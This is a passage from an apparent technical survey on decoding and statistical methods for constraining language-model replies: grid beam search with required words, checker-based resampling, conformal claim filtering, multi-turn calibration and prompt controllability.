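| Generate | Water them every day (end marker) | 2 |

The program returns the most probable finished reply from the group with both words. "Water them in" can't push "Water them every" out of the search, even if it is more probable, because the two are in different groups. The program can always start or continue the phrase, so some reply will contain it if the length limit leaves enough room.

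The guarantee covers only the phrase. "Never water them every day, even in a heatwave" also contains it but is bad advice for tomatoes in pots. The phrase can also fit badly into the sentence. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, judges much preferred replies from a model trained to use key phrases, although training can't ensure that the phrases appear.

Hokamp and Liu tested their method on translation, with a simulated user who supplied up to three missing words after each attempt. After three rounds, BLEU for English to German rose from 18.4 to 43.9. The missing words came from the reference translation, so some of that rise was inevitable.

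Each required word adds another group of partial replies to the search, so ten required words make the search take roughly ten times as much computation. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reduces the computation by dividing a single, fixed-size set of partial replies among the groups.

Papay and Klinger found that grid beam search also tends to leave rare words until last. Suppose a reply must contain "water" and "potash". One partial reply contains "water" and has a log-probability of −3, while another contains "potash" and has −7. Because both contain one required word, the search compares them directly and ranks the first higher, even though it still lacks the rarer word.

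Their version subtracts an estimate of the remaining difficulty. If "potash" has an average probability of 0.001 and "water" has 0.1, the scores become −3 − 6.9 = −9.9 and −7 − 2.3 = −9.3, so the second reply scores higher. In their experiments, this correction removed the bias and produced more probable text.

### Generating until a checker approves

In resampling, which Rashkin and colleagues combined with control codes, the system generates several complete drafts and sends the first that passes a check. An exact check, such as looking for a question mark, guarantees that the reply has the property, as long as the system has a prewritten reply that passes the check to send when every draft fails. Checks for faithfulness are not exact, so they guarantee only that the checker approved the reply.

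Suppose a checker passes 95% of faithful drafts and 10% of unfaithful ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts from a fairly reliable model and from a poor one.

| | 30% of drafts unfaithful | 70% of drafts unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful drafts approved | 665 | 285 |
| Unfaithful drafts approved | 30 | 70 |
| Share of approved drafts that are unfaithful | 4.3% | 19.7% |
| Chance that three attempts all fail the check | 2.8% | 26.8% |

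Nearly a fifth of the poor model's approved replies are unfaithful, compared with 4.3% of the first model's, even though the checker is equally accurate in both columns. More attempts don't lower these shares, because each new draft has the same chance of being unfaithful and still being approved.

Allowing more attempts can increase the overall share of approved replies that are unfaithful. Suppose half of the questions match the first column and half match the second. With one attempt per question, 9.5% of approved replies are unfaithful. With unlimited attempts, the share rises to 12.0%, because the extra attempts mostly add replies to the hard questions. If a model can't answer a question faithfully at all, there is a 65% chance that an unfaithful draft will be approved within ten attempts, the limit Rashkin and colleagues used.

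*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this kind of ceiling in programming tasks and argues that it applies wherever a checker sometimes passes wrong answers. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reports results for a small Llama model on 1,319 school maths problems. With a checker that passed 8% of wrong answers and rejected 15% of right ones, the model solved 94.4% of the problems on a budget of either two or three attempts per problem. With a perfect checker, raising the budget from two to three improved the better of two methods from 98.1% to 99.0%.

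If the system limits the number of attempts, it needs a fallback for when the checker rejects every draft, such as "I couldn't find a reliable answer." Sending the last draft instead would be a serious mistake, because even with the more reliable model, 270 of the 305 drafts that the checker rejects (89%) are unfaithful.

A better checker, one that passed only 1% of unfaithful drafts, would lower the shares from 4.3% to 0.4% and from 19.7% to 2.4%. Giving a checker the conversation as well as the source can improve it. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) splits each turn into separate claims and compares them with both. Including the conversation made its checker substantially better at finding contradictions.

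### Removing doubtful claims

A reply with one false claim may contain several useful true ones. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) therefore remove individual claims, using a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide how many.

The designer first collects calibration questions. A model answers them, a program splits each answer into claims, and people label every claim true or false. Another program scores the model's confidence in each claim. In one version, the model answers the question five more times, and a claim scores higher if more of those answers support it.

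For each calibration answer, the designer then finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim. Suppose there are nine answers, with these cut-offs in order:

0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.90

To make at least 80% of replies free of false claims, the designer uses the eighth-lowest of the nine cut-offs, 0.62. If the next question comes from the same source as the other nine, its own cut-off is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than 0.62.

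With n calibration questions and an accepted error rate α, the rule is to take the cut-off in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is

P(no false claim remains) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a new reply contains the claims "Tomatoes in pots dry out quickly" (0.95), "They may need water every day in hot weather" (0.80) and "The plant is native to Italy" (0.40). The program removes the claim about Italy and joins the other two.

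The guarantee applies to the share of whole replies that contain no false claim, averaged over many questions. It doesn't give each question an 80% chance of such a reply, so replies about a common plant could nearly always be right while replies about a rare one are often wrong.

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. The labels must be correct, and the program that joins the claims must not add or change anything. The score doesn't have to be accurate, but with a poor one, the method removes more true claims along with the false ones.

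Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three collections. For short biographies, it raised the share of replies without a false claim from roughly a quarter to 80%, but removed about half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, it raised that share by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed a blues guitarist, a politician, an American football player and a screenwriter. The filtered reply mentioned only the guitarist.

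### Safe because it is empty

An empty reply contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. A filter can therefore meet its target by removing nearly everything.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tests the method on systems that search up to three times before answering. It uses two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, and 60 questions from each of three collections. Without filtering, 56–76% of replies contained only supported claims. With a target of 95%, the share rose to 96–97%, but the filter kept only 4–31% of the claims, and only 10–51% of replies had any text left.

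The remaining replies were much less reliable than the target suggests. In the worst case, only 9.7% of replies had any text left. Between 2.8% and 4.2% of all replies in each test failed, and only replies with text could fail, so in that case roughly 29–43% of the replies a user could read contained an unsupported claim. The models also labelled the claims, so "supported" means that a fallible model judged them so.

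Better scores let a filter keep more claims. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) learned a combination of four scores that raised the share of claims kept on medical questions from 24% to 39%, with a target of 90%.

They also let the target vary between questions so that most replies would keep at least 70% of their claims. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed almost all of the answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. A patient may prefer the longer answer, but only if the system also shows the 63% figure. Their method checks that these figures are accurate within chosen groups, such as medical topics, so that about 70–80% of the replies labelled 70–80% contain no false claims.

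*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) searches for complete replies whose claims all score highly, instead of deleting claims afterwards. The resulting replies were more useful at the same target, especially when the claims depended on one another.

### When the questions change

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the filter on claims unlike those used to calibrate it. They supplied passages that contained the answers, so search errors could not affect the results. When they calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims written by a small Qwen model, the share of replies without false claims could fall below the target, especially in maths.

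The share also fell sharply when plausible false claims replaced some of the true ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought it back to the target but left many more replies empty. A designer would also have to know in advance how many false claims to expect.

The same assumptions are doubtful for conversations. The turns aren't exchangeable, because a follow-up question depends on the previous reply. The filter can also change what the user asks next by removing a claim.

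Models often do worse in later turns, too. In *KnowMT-Bench*, 12 of 13 models gave fewer correct facts in a conversation than in reply to a single question, and the drop was statistically significant for nine. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that spreading a task over several turns lowered average accuracy by 36.3 percentage points across eight models. The drop isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in programming conversations. But a cut-off calibrated on single questions could easily be too low for the tenth turn.

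Calibrating each turn separately doesn't hold the whole conversation to the same error rate. If each of five turns has a 10% chance of an error, the chance of at least one is 41% when the errors are independent, and can be as high as 50% when they aren't. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides one overall error allowance among the steps. Its system searches or reasons repeatedly about a question and produces a set of possible answers. The method guarantees that this set will contain the right answer if the model found it, and "Can't Answer" if it didn't. The steps all serve a single question, so the method doesn't cover conversations in which the user keeps asking new ones.

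Another solution is to calibrate on whole conversations, which can be exchangeable even though their turns are not. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide when a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions. After each clarification, a language model scores how clear the request is, and the chatbot answers once the score passes a calibrated cut-off. With a target of 90%, the request should be clear in at least 90% of conversations by the time the chatbot answers, though the answer itself may still be wrong.

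To meet any target, such a system may need to be able to decline to make a promise. It also needs calibration conversations like those it will have in use. If the company changes the model or users start asking about something new, the company has to calibrate the system again.

### Which replies can a prompt produce?

The methods described so far try to produce a particular property in a reply. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can produce that property at all under a given kind of control. They treat a conversation as a control process in which the text is the state, the user's prompts are the inputs, and a program measures a property of each reply, such as length or formality.

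A value is reachable from a particular opening if some sequence of prompts produces it. For an opening x₀ and a set of allowed prompts U, the reachable values after t turns are

R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some prompts u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = y}

The model is controllable on a set of values if, for every opening, each value can be produced by some prompt. Suppose prompts can get replies of one, two or three sentences after "Hi", but only two or three after "My tomatoes are dying". The model is then controllable on lengths of two and three sentences, but not on a length of one.

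Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues estimate these sets by sampling. They divide the possible values into N ranges and ignore any range that a random prompt reaches with a probability below p. The chance of missing one of the other ranges in m samples is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, they need

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

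and at least N samples. With ten ranges and both p and δ set to 0.05, 104 samples are enough. The result holds for any model, because it depends only on the samples and not on how the model works.

To estimate controllability, they repeat this for k random openings and keep only the values that all of them reached. They accept a value as controllable if at least a share 1 − α of openings can reach it. The number of openings must satisfy

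k ≥ log(εδ′) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits how much the estimate wrongly includes and δ′ is the accepted risk of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1 and both of the others at 0.05, this gives 57 openings. A value that fewer than 90% of openings can reach would survive all 57 with a probability of at most 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.25%.

The overall confidence is at least (1 − δ′)(1 − δ)ᵏ. With δ = 0.05 for each of the 57 openings, this lower bound is only 5%. Reducing δ to 0.0005 raises it to 92% but increases the number of samples required per opening to 194.

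Cheng and colleagues asked three small open models to write a story with a formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the prompt told the model its score and whether that was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B was not. The feedback often made models overshoot, going from too formal to too informal or the reverse.

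A model can be fully controllable and still not do what the user asks. For example, it could reach every value of formality by writing formal stories when asked for informal ones, and informal stories when asked for formal ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between the requested and actual scores. The median gap was 0.09 for Qwen3-4B with examples. The average gap was about 0.25 for a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters but no examples, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

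Other tasks were easier, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request and text of a requested length. The models tested are small ones from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do. The guarantee also applies only to the prompts, openings and measuring program used in the test. For formality, that program was a neural network, so the test shows which scores a model can reach, but readers may disagree with those scores.
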